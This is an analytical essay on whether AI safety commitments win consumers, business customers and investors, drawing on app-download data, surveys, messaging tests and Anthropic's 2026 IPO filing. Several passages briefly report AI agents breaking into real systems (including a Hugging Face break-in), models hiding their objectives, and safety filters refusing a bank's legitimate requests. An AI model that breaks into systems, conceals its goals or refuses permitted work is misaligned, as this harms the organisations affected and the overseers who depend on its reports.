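Consumers reacted within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday 27 February and by another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60% over the same two days. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

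Many people were also angry with OpenAI. The number of Americans removing ChatGPT from their phones nearly quadrupled on Saturday, and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) describes a boycott over the Pentagon contract. Some people who don't usually want limits on technology praised Anthropic. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute called its stand "applaudable", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

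The percentages make the movement look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60% and ChatGPT's would have shrunk by only 1%. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday, but part of that drop may have been due to the weekend, since Lee also puts them only 2% below the previous week.

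The dispute wasn't the only reason for Claude's rise. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the app ranked 42nd on 8 February and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. That climb began almost three weeks before the deadline, though Sensor Tower's figures suggest a later climb, with Claude rising more than 20 places after 22 February. The spokesperson also said that paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but that period includes January and most of February, before the deadline. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier with a feature that lets users import the memories another chatbot has stored about them.

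Even people who switched because of the dispute may not have been thinking about AI safety. Some probably opposed any work for the Pentagon, although Anthropic had done a lot of it. Others may have wanted to annoy Trump, who had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". In the Harris ratings, Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point on Anthropic, compared with 12 points on OpenAI, which Republicans liked better. This is weak evidence against a purely partisan explanation, because pollsters collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, mostly before the dispute peaked.

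Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) said that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. Judging by YouGov's figures, the effect among consumers was modest. Between February and July, the share of AI users who liked Claude best rose by 0.8 points. That is a respectable gain for a tool that about 6% of them preferred, but Gemini gained 6.8 points and Copilot gained 3, while ChatGPT lost 5.9. The boycott was probably not the main reason for ChatGPT's loss, because we would then expect Claude to have gained the most. The largest gains went to Google, which had no part in the dispute, and to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors.

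The episode is still the best evidence that a safety commitment can attract customers. Anthropic gave up a contract, the government confirmed this by punishing the company, and a competitor made the opposite decision the same weekend. People could understand the difference without reading a policy document. Few safety commitments offer such an easy comparison, so we can't infer from the surge how much an ordinary system card or safety framework helps to attract customers.

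### Certification labels

A label from an independent auditor could give customers a similarly simple comparison without a public fight. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Participants said they would trust an AI system more, and be more willing to use it, if it carried a certification label. The effect was larger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could address their worries about privacy more easily than their doubts about how well a system worked.

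This suggests that people value outside checks, but survey respondents don't have to act on the preferences they express. In Stanford GSB (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra noted some evidence that consumers care about price and not much about corporate responsibility. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years might also approve of a rival product's certificate but, out of habit, never try the product. The label in the study applied to a system, and a person can trust a certified product without trusting the company that makes it.

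### Do voluntary promises weaken support for laws?

Companies may benefit from safety commitments even if no customer notices them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, proposed that firms can adopt their own modest rules to prevent stricter government rules. A voter who hears that an industry is already dealing with a problem may see less need for a law.

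*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes experiments that measured how information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes changed people's support for government regulation. The participants were voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. The experiments covered six environmental issues. According to the paper, hardly any other researchers had studied whether voluntary action changes what voters want.

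Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The activists' response is the most surprising, because one might expect them to be the quickest to suspect greenwashing. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

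If the same is true of AI, joint pledges should worry critics more than one company's safety framework. If only Anthropic adopts a framework, the lack of one at other companies is still an obvious reason for a law. The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to the conditions in the experiments, because six large companies signed it. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

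Americans' demand for rules has stayed high despite voluntary pledges. In September 2026, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. The pledges may still have reduced that demand, since support might have been higher without them. The poll also came out the day after the accord, too early to capture any reaction to it.

The effect is probably smaller for AI than for the environment. Malhotra and colleagues told participants about the voluntary programmes, whereas most people may never hear about AI companies' commitments. Those who do hear may not believe them, because few people think the companies are sincere about limiting harm. AI agents have also broken into other companies' systems since the commitments began, which makes it harder to argue that the industry has the problem under control.

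Officials, however, do read the pledges. A legislator who is unsure about a complicated bill can point to a voluntary agreement as a reason to wait. The Trump administration accepted an accord that added no regulatory requirements, but it already disliked strict rules on AI. We therefore can't tell whether the companies' promises changed its mind or gave it a convenient alternative.

### Does talking about danger backfire?

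Talking about safety can also remind people of the danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that by associating Anthropic with safety, Amodei implies that AI in general is unsafe, a mistake that airlines learned to avoid.

Gioino draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines had unwritten rules for their advertisements by the 1930s. They avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke these rules in the 1980s, when it assured passengers of its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

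The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish much about AI. Popp's evidence concerns what airlines thought would frighten passengers, not how passengers reacted. The effect of Pan Am's campaign can't be separated from that of the bombing. And an airline can say nothing about safety because public authorities certify its aircraft before anyone boards, whereas an AI company that said nothing would leave its customers with no assurance.

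In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei argued instead that people distrust AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because executives talk about the risks. He has an obvious interest in thinking so. Laughlin reports that average trust in ten AI brands peaked in October 2025 and had fallen by April 2026, and links the fall to layoffs, deepfakes, and stories about chatbots harming people's mental health or privacy. The fall came well before the warnings of September 2026, but Amodei and others had given earlier warnings, so the timing doesn't settle whether he is right.

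If warnings do lower trust, they may hurt a company that says "AI is dangerous and we are careful" less than they hurt its competitors. Anthropic has made danger a larger part of its public image than its main rivals have, yet it gained 1.4 points in Morning Consult's figures while seven of the ten brands declined. But 73% of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, so such a small gain doesn't prove that warnings gave it an advantage.

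Campaigners have tested which messages about AI risk move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This made people choose between messages that they might all have rated highly if they had scored them separately.

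Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second-to-last in most groups. Adults aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of six themes.

A second set of tests looked at who gives the warning. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each statement. The first script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't.

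For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed real. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people dumber, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, a real incident seems to persuade people who aren't convinced by executives' warnings. Those warnings may therefore be worth less as publicity than critics assume, at least among conservatives.

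The participants also supported six specific regulations, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. The combined argument that Engagious recommends includes the claim that these rules are necessary because the companies aren't taking safety seriously. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, a convincing voluntary programme would weaken that claim.

Neither test measured trust in a company. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and Engagious wanted to build support for regulation. Someone unpersuaded by a message about extinction could still think better of Anthropic for raising the subject, while someone terrified by it could blame Anthropic for building the technology.

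### Do business customers pay for safety?

Anthropic's claim that safety sells is mainly about business customers. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. This is plausible, since a bank that lets an AI agent work on its systems wants one that follows instructions, keeps secrets and doesn't delete files, and research on controlling AI can help with all of that.

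But reliability is only one part of safety, the part that customers notice. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons protects the public, but a bank gains almost nothing from it. The filter might even refuse some of the bank's legitimate requests, if its staff work on anything that sounds dangerous. The businesses that reward Anthropic for reliability therefore give it little reason to spend money on reducing the catastrophic risks that its founders say they worry about most.

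Businesses also care how good the models are. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees this as a slowdown and attributes it largely to customers finding Anthropic's models less impressive than OpenAI's for a time, though he says the season may have contributed. If he's right, a reputation for safety didn't stop customers from noticing that a rival had improved.

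The stand against the Pentagon may have driven away some of Anthropic's business customers even as it attracted consumers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, regardless of how the court cases end. Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. That could matter far more than the $200 million in defence deals, about 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

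### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic presents safety to investors as both part of its identity and a danger to its business. It describes itself as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic calls this legal structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

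Risks take up about a third of Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on them, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public. The filing covers the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, models that hide their objectives, and four Anthropic models that broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

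Companies have a legal reason to list every possible risk, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that a company hid a risk it had described. A long list is therefore weak evidence of candour. Mills nevertheless calls Anthropic's filing "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He points out that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and thinks Anthropic also plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Both judgements can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a share offering but milder than those in Amodei's essays.

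If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe is a good way to raise money. Anthropic was writing for investors, the people such talk is supposed to impress, and it tried to sound like a normal company. Its lawyers may simply have preferred dull language, but critics can't easily cite the filing as an example of selling through fear.

Some analysts expected Anthropic's commitment to safety to make its shares less attractive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the company's duty to consider humanity's benefit might lead some investors to value the stock lower. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards delay new products or limit what Anthropic can earn from its most capable models. A safety failure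 would also be expensive, through lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. An investor could therefore want Anthropic to be only as careful as it must be to avoid a disaster.

Anthropic admits in the filing that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, the company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself, and will not slow down unilaterally. Any choice between safety and growth would fall mostly to its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting them overrule the Trust if employees agree.

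In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release would still do so after the company missed a revenue target. Shareholders who bought partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety might support a pause then, while others might sue or sell.
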